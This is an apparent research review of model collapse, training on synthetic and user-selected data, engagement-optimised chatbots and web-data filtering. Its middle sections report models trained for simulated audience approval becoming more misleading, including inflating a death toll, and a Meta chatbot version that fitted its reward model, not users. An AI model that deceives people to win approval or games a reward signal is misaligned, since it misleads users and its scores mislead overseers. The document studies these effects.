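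*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, 2026) introduced collapsebench, a tool that automates the loop of generating text, selecting it and training on it. Its experiments repeatedly applied continual pretraining to existing language models, which is closer to what companies do than training tiny models on children's stories. When the share of synthetic text was high, accuracy fell consistently. Realistic data cleaning reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. These results are better evidence about language models than theorems about bell curves, but they apply only to high shares of synthetic text.

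Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, asked whether a model can keep learning at all if it can't recognize its own words. They describe a game in which an opponent secretly chooses a language (a set of valid sentences) and reveals examples one at a time. The model has to reach a point after which everything it writes is new and valid. In the replay version, the opponent may also repeat anything the model has written, including its mistakes.

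If a model generates the sentence "The last bus leaves at 1 a.m.", that sentence might later appear in its training data. Training can't distinguish a real example from the model's own earlier mistake. The simplest defense is to exclude any example that matches the model's earlier output. This can work, but it also excludes real sentences that the model happened to generate first.

Whether replay does lasting harm depends on how strict the goal is:

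- If the model can succeed after a fixed number of examples, whichever language the opponent chose, replay makes no difference. The model doesn't even need more examples.
- If the necessary number of examples depends on the language, replay can make an otherwise possible task impossible.
- If the model has to commit to a description of the whole language and not just write valid sentences, replay can defeat it even when there are only finitely many languages to choose from.

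The successful strategies resemble what developers already do, such as cleaning their data and watermarking model output. But the game only requires sentences to be new and valid. A model could win while writing about a single topic, so the results don't show whether these strategies prevent the loss of variety.

### Predictions for real corpora

Real training corpora accumulate text more than they replace it. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so developers can still train on pages from before ChatGPT. AI-written text makes up about a quarter of the pages in its latest crawls, and Graphite estimates that about half of new English-language articles are AI-written. If the bell-curve theory applied directly, AI's share of new articles would be close to the point where progress starts to slow. The theory is too simple to rely on for an exact threshold, but it suggests that AI's share of new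 text matters more than its share of the whole archive.

Sampling error is probably a minor problem in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. A word that makes up one token in a billion would appear about 15,000 times, so random sampling would almost never miss it. Consistent bias is more worrying, because larger samples don't reduce it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models got worse faster when each generation produced its text at a low temperature, which makes a model favor its most probable words.

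Suppose that every model writes about the night bus 10 percent less often than its training text does. Each round adds a batch of the same size as the original corpus, and any human text in the new batches mentions the night bus as often as before. This is how much of the topic's original share would remain in the training text:

| Training text | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
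| Latest model's output only | 12% | 0% |
| All text so far, with no new human text | 77% | 0%, very slowly |
| All text so far, with AI writing 90% of each new batch | 81% | 53% |
| All text so far, with AI writing half of each new batch | 93% | 91% |

Old text slows the decline, but only new human text stops it. Even then, the topic doesn't fully recover, whereas in Turgeman and Tirer's theory the error eventually disappears. The results differ because their model has no lasting bias toward some data. Real assistants have such biases, and users add more when they choose which outputs to publish.

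The web also contains text from many models. If their mistakes differ, some will cancel out, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports a benefit from this variety. The benefit is smaller when the models share a habit. If most of them describe time as a river, the metaphor will still be common in their combined output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that most research on this has studied a single model trained on its own text, so there is less evidence about the mixture of text that developers collect.

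Human editing helps when it adds information the model lacked. Correcting the bus times in an AI draft adds new information to the corpus, whereas fixing only the commas adds very little. A detector may still label the corrected page AI-written. In the theories, every example is either real or synthetic, but a large part of the web now falls between the two.

Together, these results make a sudden breakdown of large models unlikely. It is more plausible that models will slowly lose rare material and gain less from each new crawl. The risk is greatest where little old text exists and AI writes most of the new text. That could be true of a small language or any event after 2022.

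### Have deployed models collapsed?

Turgeman and Tirer begin by observing that generative models have kept improving dramatically, even though developers still train them on uncurated web data. If a small amount of AI-written text were enough to ruin a model, the damage should have appeared by now, so the continued improvement is good evidence against the most alarming predictions of model collapse.

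It is weaker evidence against a gradual loss of rare text. Better algorithms and post-training could raise a model's test scores while its knowledge of obscure subjects declined. Averages can hide such losses. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports an example from a training loop that generated small pictures of clothes and accessories and added random noise to some of them before reusing them. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, so a count of bags alone would not have shown that the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share.

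Today's models give similar answers to open-ended questions, as they would if model collapse were happening. But post-training could also make their answers similar without repeated training on model output, so the similarity doesn't show that AI-written training data are responsible.

A developer could test for collapse by training two copies of the same model, one on crawls from before ChatGPT and the other on an equal amount of recent text, with identical cleaning and post-training. The developer would then compare how well they predict human writing that neither has seen, including both common kinds and rare ones, such as local history or poetry in a minority language. The test writing would have to predate both sets of crawls, or the newer model would have an unfair advantage. If the newer model did worse on rare writing but not on common writing, AI-written text would be the most likely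 cause. Training a third copy on recent text with the AI-written pages removed could help confirm this.

### Synthetic data made on purpose

Companies also generate training data deliberately, even though training on model output can be harmful. A developer can choose what to generate, check it, and decide how much to use, whereas a crawler collects whatever people have published.

Checking is especially important because it adds information from outside the model. Suppose a model writes a thousand solutions to math problems and 300 of them are correct. If a program checks the answers and discards the incorrect solutions, the next model trains on better work than the first one usually produced. If all thousand go into the corpus, the next model learns the mistakes too. The checked set can still lack variety because it may leave out unusual methods.

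The effect of synthetic text also depends on its type. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied a single round of large-scale pretraining. Models trained on a mix of natural text and model-rephrased web pages learned considerably faster. Models trained on mixtures with textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch did notably worse on several kinds of text, especially when there was little training data. A rephrased page can keep the original's facts and subject, even an obscure subject, while a textbook written from scratch draws only on the model's own knowledge and habits.

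*It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model on synthetic data alone. This is consistent with the proof in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) that a loop using only synthetic data always collapses. The proof concerns models that keep learning from their own unchecked output, while a recipe of this kind can use a stronger model that was trained on human text. The proof would apply only if each new model then wrote the entire corpus for the next, with nobody checking the text or adding to it.

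## What happens when users choose which AI outputs survive

When people choose which of a model's outputs to keep, and the next model trains on those, each generation produces more of what people chose. If the training data contain nothing else, the models eventually produce little besides the most popular kind of output. Text from other sources limits the effect, unless that text is changing in the same direction. The mathematics is solid, but the experiments are small and usually use formulas or classifiers in place of people. Two projects with larger models, one of them at Meta, trained chatbots to win approval, but neither tested what happens when the chosen text reaches the public web.

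### From one choice to the next model

Midjourney, an image generator, gives users four pictures per request and enlarges the one they pick. JourneyDB, a public dataset, includes only the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses this as its example of a user-curated loop.

They give each output *x* a reward r(x), a number for how strongly people favor it. Someone who sees *K* outputs picks *x* with this probability:

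e^r(x) / (the sum of e^r over all K outputs)

An output's chance of being chosen from a set is proportional to e^r, so an output with twice the e^r of another in the same set is twice as likely to be chosen.

Let p_t(x) be the probability that the model in round *t* produces *x*. If *K* is large, the outputs in a set are a fair sample of everything the model produces, so they hold about K × A_t tickets in total, where A_t is the model's average per output. A copy of *x* therefore wins with probability e^r(x) / (K × A_t). The set has *K* places where *x* could appear, so the two *K*s cancel. If the next model reproduces its training data exactly, the result is:

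p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^r(x) / A_t

After *t* rounds, the probability of *x* is proportional to p_0(x) × e^(t × r(x)). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common kind of post-training, rewards a model for answers people prefer and penalizes it for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of RLHF is proportional to p_0(x) × e^(r(x)/β), so *t* rounds of the loop are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. Developers choose the penalty and the raters in RLHF, but nobody chooses them in a public loop, where the equivalent penalty weakens with each round.

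The formula also shows how fast the model changes. The next average is the average of the squared ticket numbers divided by A_t, which works out to:

A_{t+1} = A_t + V_t / A_t

Here V_t is the variance of the ticket numbers. As long as some outputs are more popular than others, the average rises. It can't rise past the highest value, so the variance must eventually fall to zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for any *K* of at least 2. In the end, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the first model did.

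In a loop without selection, chance determines what disappears, and larger samples slow the loss. When people choose which outputs survive, larger samples don't slow it, because the choices push in the same direction every round. Whether that is good depends on people's reasons for choosing, but the formula is the same for a considered judgment and a hasty click.

### How bait takes over

Suppose 10 percent of a model's posts are bait, and users are twice as likely to keep a bait post as a plain post in the same set. The odds of bait then double every round, from 1 to 9 at the start to 32 to 9 after five rounds. By then, 32 of every 41 posts are bait, or 78 percent.

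| Share of bait after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many posts per choice | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% | 99% |
| Four posts per choice | 10% | 15% | 23% | 32% | 44% | 57% | 95% |
| Two posts per choice | 10% | 13% | 17% | 21% | 27% | 34% | 73% |
| Many posts per choice, half the data fixed at 10% bait | 10% | 14% | 17% | 20% | 22% | 23% | 25% |

Bait posts still take over when people have fewer posts to choose from, but more slowly. When offered only two, people pick a bait post over a plain one two times in three, so the share of bait posts can grow by at most a third per round.

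Reference data changes the outcome in the last row, where it makes up half of each training set and is always 10 percent bait. Bait settles at 25 percent. At that point, 40 percent of the posts people choose are bait, and averaging that with the 10 percent in the reference data gives 25 percent.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that when training includes reference data, the average reward still ends up higher than it started. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data, but only if user-chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs users choose from each time. If users choose from four pictures, the share must be less than a quarter.

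The experiments ran for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, with a classifier in place of users. When the classifier favored airplanes, the model ended up producing almost only airplanes. When it favored any picture it could classify confidently, some categories still grew at the expense of others, although the rule wasn't meant to favor any category. When two-thirds of the pictures in each round were real, the categories stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose.

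### When the reference data changes too

The reference half of the example never changes, but fresh human text does. People also write for engagement, so the share of bait in their writing can rise as well. The next table shows where the loop settles if bait makes up 10 or 20 percent of the human text:

| User-chosen AI text in each round | Human text has 10% bait | Human text has 20% bait |
|---|---|---|
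| 25% | 13% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 37% |
| 75% | 57% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% | 84% |

AI text now makes up about a quarter of Common Crawl. At that share, the loop would raise bait only from 10 to 13 percent of the data, even if users had chosen all the AI text in this way, which they surely haven't. Bait would increase much more if its share of human writing rose from 10 to 20 percent. The loop becomes the larger influence only when AI text makes up more of the data. This estimate of the loop's effect assumes a twofold preference for bait, and a stronger preference would make the effect larger.

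In the worst case, human writers copy whatever they see. If the share of bait in new human text always matched the share in the model's output, bait would take over even if half the data were human, though more slowly. It would reach 79 percent after ten rounds instead of 78 percent after five. Text collected years ago can't change in this way, but it contains some bait and no recent news.

### When people want different things

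The example assumes that everyone prefers bait. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies two groups with different preferences, where one group makes a fixed share of the choices and the other makes the rest. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, both groups' favorites survive even without reference data. If neither group likes the other's favorites, each group's favorites settle at a share of the text equal to that group's share of the choices.

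Whether the posts a minority prefers survive depends on how strong people's preferences are. Suppose people who prefer plain posts make 30 percent of the choices, and everyone else prefers bait equally strongly. If each group favors its preferred kind two to one, plain posts eventually disappear. Once nearly everything is bait, the 30 percent double the share of plain posts and the other 70 percent halve it, which multiplies it by 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.95, each round. If each group favors its preferred kind ten to one, plain posts settle at about 26 percent, close to the minority's 30 percent share of the choices.

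Text that neither group likes best disappears in any case. The proof also assumes that selection never favors such text. This rules out a compromise that both groups like fairly well, which might do better on a real platform than either group's favorite.

Companies also choose which outputs survive. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model's owner filters its outputs first and the public then upvotes and shares some of what is left. If the owner and the public want exactly the same outputs, variety disappears fastest. If their favorites partly overlap, only the outputs they both favor survive. If they have no favorites in common, the owner determines the range and the public chooses within it.

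The owner has the advantage in this loop because each new model trains on the owner's picks, and the public chooses only from what that model produces. If every text had to win both choices before training, its two ticket numbers would be multiplied together, so it wouldn't matter who chose first. The paper also proves that no loop of this kind can at once keep both sides' separate favorites, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point.

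### When tastes follow what people see

People may come to like what a model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to the loop with a second formula:

new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × the model's average output

In this formula, β is the speed at which tastes change. Without reference data, the loop can get stuck on any item, depending on where it starts. If an item is common enough at first and tastes are close enough to it, the model produces more of it, people like it more, and it crowds out everything else. With enough reference data, the loop has only one stable outcome and reaches it from any starting point.

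With the strong preferences used in the main experiment, the proof applies only when less than about one item in ten billion in the training set is synthetic. In practice, far less reference data was enough. Wei and colleagues ran the loop for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who began by liking airplanes. Without real pictures, airplanes rose from 10 to more than 95 percent of the output. When the users began by liking cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90 percent real pictures, both runs stayed close to an even mix. With half real pictures, airplanes settled at around 50 percent.

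The same thing happened with text. The small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, generated short news items in four categories. When the simulated users preferred sports, more than 90 percent of the items were about sports by the tenth round.

But these experiments provide little evidence about changing tastes. In the main runs, tastes moved only 1 percent of the way toward the model's output each round, so the results mostly match those with fixed tastes. When tastes changed faster, airplanes took over more slowly. Exposure makes lock-in worse only after the output has become one-sided. In the early rounds the output was still varied, so moving toward it weakened users' preference for airplanes.

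The contents of the reference data also matter. Wei and colleagues tried to keep four of the ten categories above 8 percent each. When half the data was real and evenly mixed across the categories, all four fell short. When the real data contained mostly those four categories, all of them stayed above 8 percent, even though only a third of the data was real. The total cost was about 7 percent higher, in a calculation that priced rarer pictures higher.

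Wei and colleagues also report that an earlier paper, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025), found that reference data keeps a loop stable when people disagree and their choices are noisy. That result assumes that people's tastes don't change.

### Models that train on each other's output

A user's choice can also have side effects that return through another model. Suppose one model writes captions, another draws pictures from them, and each trains on the other's output. Users keep captions that are 1 point clearer but 1 point less detailed. Vaguer captions lead to vaguer pictures, and half of any lost detail is missing from the next captions too. The total loss of detail grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 points. If each lost point of detail also makes captions 0.8 points less clear, they lose 1.6 points of clarity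 and gain only 1, which leaves them 0.6 points less clear than if users had never chosen the clearer ones.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, describe this kind of reversal. They prove that two linked models settle if both train on enough real data, and they work out when more user selection would help or harm. Their numerical example of captions and pictures is flawed, because with the numbers they chose, repeated training would move the models ever further from the balance point they analyze. The reversal doesn't depend on those numbers, since it also occurs with the numbers above, where the models do settle.

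They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with two image models, one for simulated users who liked warm colors and one for users who liked cool colors. Raising the user-chosen share of the warm model's data from 50 to 60 percent increased the model's score with its own users, as long as no more than 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the other model. When much more came from the other model, the score fell, which is not very surprising, because many of the extra pictures came from a model trained to please people with the opposite taste.

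A test with text didn't show a reversal. Two copies of a Qwen model, one for summarizing and one for paraphrasing, trained only on each other's material, and their scores on their own tasks barely changed. At half a billion weights, Qwen was the largest language model in the experiments by Ferbach, Wei, Zhang and their colleagues. None of those experiments involved choices made by people.

### Training on a simulated audience's choices

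El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used larger models and more realistic writing. They had Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion weights, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every item, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. They then trained each model on the versions that most of this simulated audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

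After one round of training, each model competed with its original self before the same kind of audience. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading statements. These are the results for the second method:

| Task | Model | Contests won | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
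| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist campaign language and encouragement of harmful behavior also became more common in both models. Overall, nine of ten measures of harm rose, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One post changed the death toll of a bombing from 78, the figure in the news story, to 80.

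El and Zou report the largest increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, where it rose 188.6 percent, from about one post in 60 to one in 21. Llama's posts became more popular and less misleading, so posts don't always have to be false to win approval.

The paper's summary is confusing in places. It describes one model's 56.3 percent win rate as a 6.3 percent increase in sales, although the study involved no real purchases. It pairs that figure with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing that came from a different training method, while the rise in the run that produced the 6.3-point gain was 5.7 percent. The election figures combine results from two models.

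It's also unclear whether the audience's choices caused the harm. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning hardly any more contests, so training the model on its own output may have been partly responsible. A model trained on randomly picked versions would have shown how much the choices added, but the comparison included only the original models and the two training methods.

Real people shared the simulated audience's preferences to some extent. They chose the trained Llama's sales pitch over the original model's in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. El and Zou ran this check only for sales.

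### Engagement as the goal of a product

Meta has used a loop of this kind on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), by Nie, Guan and colleagues, describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. The stated goal was to increase engagement.

For each new version, the team collected conversations with the previous one. Annotators marked the more engaging reply in each pair, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Other models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. The team then generated several replies to messages from real users, kept the best-scoring ones, trained the next version on them, and trained it further with RLHF.

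Meta released eight of the versions to the public between July 2024 and April 2025 and tested each for a week on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much active users did with them. These tests provide much stronger evidence than the simulations did that a company can raise engagement by repeatedly training on what people respond to.

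Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7 percent of the time on conversations from internal testing. With real users, regular use barely changed and activity fell by 2.9 percent. Training had fitted the model to the reward model's scoring more than to users' preferences. Afterward, the team treated a reward-model win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

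Several of Meta's precautions resemble adding reference data. Each version started from Llama 3.1 and trained partly on Llama's original example answers. The team limited any one character to 3 percent of the conversations and removed near-duplicates. It also watched for emoji, long replies and stock phrases that might raise scores without improving the conversation. These measures may help explain why 15 rounds didn't produce the collapse that the formula predicts for a loop trained only on the outputs users select.

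As engagement rose, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent. But a one-week test can't show whether people were glad, months later, to have spent more time chatting with an AI character.

### From private loops to the public web

El and Zou trained their models directly on the winning messages, and Meta used private conversations in post-training. In both projects, the text that people or models preferred went straight into the next round of training, without being diluted by other text in a public corpus.

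Selection on the web is weaker, because likes don't change how many copies of a post a crawler stores. If a site owner publishes all twenty headlines a model wrote, all twenty can enter the next training corpus, even if readers click on only two.

A platform that trains its own models could measure the effect of users' choices by training one copy of a model on a random sample of AI-written posts and another on an equal number of the most-liked ones, matched for length, topic and author. Each copy would then write new posts for users to react to, and the platform would repeat the process for several rounds. If the two copies' posts became steadily more different, users' choices would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment with each set of posts mixed into ordinary web text, in the proportions found in a real corpus, would show how much of the effect remains.

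## Filtering web text before training

Developers rarely filter web pages for engagement bait specifically. Length rules remove most viral posts, but a competently written clickbait article can pass every filter. So can an AI-written page, which some quality classifiers probably rate too highly. A detector can remove most AI-written pages while also removing a modest share of human-written ones, though that share varies by language.

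### One pipeline from start to finish

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in enough detail to follow a web page through every stage. The developers started with 104 crawls from Common Crawl, dating from 2013 to the end of 2024.

| Stage completed | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language identification | 38.7 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
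| Removal of near copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality selection and mixing | 3.15 billion |

About one page in 80 reached the final mix. Many of the others were copies or weren't in English.

Text extraction strips menus, ads and code from a web page and keeps the main text. It usually removes any count of likes or shares too, so later stages can't distinguish a popular page from an ignored one. The choice of extraction program affects how much text survives. In *AICC* (2025), a model-based extractor yielded 372 billion tokens after filtering, compared with 317 billion for a second corpus that went through the same filters.

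The rules come next. Length rules removed about 40 percent of all pages, and symbol rules removed another 22 percent. Other rules delete lines with phrases such as "read more...", or reject a page if it has fewer than five sentences or if at least a fifth of its sentences look suspicious, for instance because they have many capitalized words. The viral post is too short to pass, though a page that collects fifty such posts might. The clickbait article may lose its "read more" line, but one lurid headline above thirty ordinary sentences is well below the one-fifth limit. The AI-written guide passes easily because it has complete sentences and tidy punctuation.

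Many pipelines identify a page's language first. The Olmo developers saved computing time by doing this after applying most of their filtering rules, and kept pages that a small classifier was at least 65 percent sure were English. This step removed only 6.2 billion pages. More than half of a typical crawl isn't in English, so the earlier rules must already have discarded most pages in other languages.

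To find near copies, a program compares every sequence of five tokens in two pages. It treats the pages as duplicates if they share at least about 80 percent of the sequences found in either. Suppose two sites run the same clickbait article under different headlines, and each version is 1,000 tokens long, including a ten-token headline. Each version has 996 sequences, of which 986 don't touch the headline. The versions share 986 of 1,006 sequences, or 98 percent, so the program keeps only one. Even if a hundred sites copied the article this way, the training data would include it only once.

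Among duplicate copies, the pipeline keeps the one with the latest crawl date. If a site tested several headlines and settled on the one with the most clicks, the pipeline will likely keep that one. If the site had a model reword the whole article, the pipeline would keep both versions because they would share few sequences.

Finally, one classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics and another ranked them for quality. The developers discarded the bottom 40 percent of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. The clickbait article therefore had to outrank other pages about transportation, which is easier than outranking physics lectures. To decide how much of each topic to use, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would lead to the best scores on their tests. The mixture they chose had a far larger share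 of science and programming than the web does, which probably left less room for the topics where clickbait is common.

Posts can still return to the training data in rewritten form. A later stage of Olmo 3's training used 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from posts and comments in academic Reddit forums. A model can learn facts from such questions without learning the posts' wording.

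### How quality classifiers score a page

Two of the best-known quality classifiers come from FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM. *OPEN-1B* (2026) took most of its pretraining data from the corpora they produced.

FineWeb-Edu's developers had Llama 3 70B rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. Pages usually need at least a 3 to be kept. The smaller model can read only 512 tokens at once, so *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) scores each part of a longer text and averages the results. An article with a clickbait opening that scores 1 and two useful parts that score 4 would average 3 and pass, but it would fail if the model read only the opening.

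DataComp-LM's classifier instead learned to tell good examples from random web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show what the score of such a classifier would be if it worked perfectly:

score = G / (G + W)

*G* is how common a kind of text is among the good examples, and *W* is how common it is on the web, both per million. Text with a *G* of 2 and a *W* of 1 scores 0.67. Text with a *G* of 4 and a *W* of 8 scores only 0.33, even though it is twice as common among the good examples as the first kind. The classifier therefore favors text that is common among the good examples relative to the web. This should count against clickbait, whose stock phrases are common on the web and rare in careful explanations.

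Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on increasingly strict selections. Stricter selection generally improved the models' scores on a science exam, but with most sets of good examples, the strictest selections made the models worse at predicting those examples. So the classifier helps mainly by removing text that resembles the rest of the web, and less by finding text that resembles the good examples. The researchers conclude that the classifier's scores reflect style and subject more than any general quality.

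That may be enough to catch crude clickbait, which is largely a matter of style, but it won't reliably separate a true story with a lurid headline from a false one in sober prose. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the good examples also have a question-and-answer style. Clickbait often uses questions too, so a page titled "Why is your bus always late?" might get a better score than a plain report of the same facts.

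### What newer filters changed

Developers of later filters have mostly worried that the earlier ones removed too much. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard rules would have kept 12.7 billion of its 39.1 billion pages, while its own looser rules kept 34.2 billion. It lowered the minimum length from about 50 words to 25 and dropped a rule against pages on which many lines end in an ellipsis, as teasers often do.

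To compensate, they trained a model to give each page nine scores, for qualities such as writing, logic and knowledge. They removed pages that scored badly on writing, coherence, completeness or safety, which left 23.2 billion. Models with 3 billion weights did 1.8 percent better on average when trained on this corpus than when trained on earlier ones. But none of the nine scores measures whether a headline is exaggerated or a page is written to provoke its readers.

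*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses different filters for different subjects because the standard rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in its web pages on science, code and math. Other developers have extended quality classifiers beyond English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that one project trained a separate classifier for each of 20 languages.

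Scoring lines instead of whole pages is the change that could help most with clickbait. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) did this for a 10-billion-token sample of web text, and about 8 percent of the lines it examined scored below 0.5. Such a filter could delete a teaser and keep the useful article below it, if its training examples labeled teasers as bad.

With enough computing power, filtering might stop helping. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* projects that unfiltered Common Crawl would outperform the filtered versions it tested, but this could take up to about 10^30 operations, far more than current training runs use. The web pages it used also date from before 2023, so they contain little AI-written text.

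### Whether quality classifiers favor AI-written text

In 2020, text that looked machine-written was usually bad. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020) ran detectors of machine-written text on half a billion pages and found that the detectors worked well as filters for poor writing. Many of the pages they flagged were machine translations, essays for sale or attempts to rank higher in search results.

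Since then, developers have trained quality classifiers on AI-written examples of good text. Such examples make up much of DataComp-LM's set, to which Olmo 3's developers added two collections of chatbot conversations. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DataComp-LM's classifier with one of its own. A language model wrote 190,000 of the 200,000 good examples for that second classifier, including textbooks and stories. *MiniCPM4* (2025) also includes AI-written textbook material among its good examples.

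The formula for the score suggests how a classifier could come to favor text that sounds AI-written. In a simplified case, the classifier can tell only whether a text sounds AI-written, and half of its good examples do, compared with 1 percent of the random web pages, as might be true of pages from before ChatGPT. It would give AI-sounding text a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or 0.98, and all other text 0.5/(0.5 + 0.99), or 0.34. If 24 percent of the random pages sounded AI-written, the scores would be 0.68 and 0.40. Retraining on recent web pages would therefore reduce the bias but not remove it. Real classifiers use many other features, so their bias could be much smaller.

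*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) is the closest thing to a test. It used a Qwen model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar Nvidia classifiers each rose by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5 to 7 percent of the pages went from failing to passing. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

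The rewritten text was both AI-written and encyclopedic, so a person who rewrote the pages in the same style might have raised the scores just as much. The result is also weak evidence of how the AI-written pages already on the web score, since many of them are product descriptions that would score badly whoever wrote them. Someone could settle whether AI authorship itself affects the scores by having people and language models write pages on the same subjects, at the same length and for the same purpose, and comparing the results.

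The ratings used to train the classifiers may be part of the problem. When students rated 100 of the pages using the same instructions, they scored them 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the usual gap may be smaller.

### Removing AI text with a detector

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pages, of which 24 percent are AI-written, and a detector with 80 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity.

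| | AI-written | Human | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,400 | 7,600 | 24% |
| Removed | 1,920 | 228 | |
| Left | 480 | 7,372 | 6.1% |

The developer removes four-fifths of the AI-written pages and loses 3 percent of the human-written ones. Running the same detector again wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistakes.

A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and their errors were fully independent, removing every page that either one flagged would leave 1.3 percent AI text and remove 5.9 percent of the human pages. Real detectors tend to miss some of the same texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found a correlation of 0.27 between the misses of Open Pangram and Binoculars on one test. With that correlation, the pair would leave 2.7 percent AI text.

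Scoring every page is computationally feasible. Open Pangram scored about 30 pages a second. At that rate, one machine would take about ten years to score the 9.7 billion pages left after Olmo 3's deduplication, and 1,000 machines would take less than four days.

Accuracy varies by language, which is the larger difficulty. The next table applies Open Pangram's measured error rates to the estimated AI shares for August 2026. For human-written pages without English, it uses an assumed false positive rate of 1 percent, which the researchers targeted when they set the detector's cutoff.

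| Pages | AI share before | AI share after | Human pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| English and another language | 20.2% | 9.0% | 28.5% |
| No English | 17.0% | 11.6% | 1% (assumed) |

The filter would discard more than a quarter of the human writing on bilingual pages, such as those of a community group that publishes in English and Welsh, and would keep most of the AI text in languages other than English. A developer who looked only at English pages would miss both problems and think the filter worked fairly well. The false alarms also cluster on particular sites, probably because a site's template triggers them, so the filter could remove a small site entirely.

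A better detector would help. Pangram's newest commercial detector caught 71 percent of the AI text in a test on other languages, compared with Open Pangram's 36 percent, but the company charges by the word. Developers can also use detector scores to set how likely each text is to enter the next round of training, instead of deleting texts. A human page that the detector misjudges would still have some chance of getting in. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) tests this method on two small models over ten generations.

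### Screening by popularity

A developer could keep only pages from well-connected sites, where AI text is less common. The most central 1 percent of domains hold about 30 percent of the pages studied in *The uneven rise*. The AI share of those pages has risen 16 points since December 2021 from a very low base, so it is roughly 18 percent. Keeping only these domains would lower the AI share from 24 to about 18 percent but discard about 70 percent of all pages. The detector in the first example lowers the AI share much further and discards far fewer pages. Keeping only the top 0.001 percent of domains would lower the AI share to 11.6 percent but leave less than 3 percent of the pages.

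The "brain rot" experiment suggests doing the opposite, removing text because it was popular. Crawled pages rarely include reliable counts of likes, so only platforms and their licensees could easily do this. This filter would also remove widely shared explanations and public warnings, and it isn't clear that popularity itself does any harm.

### Older archives

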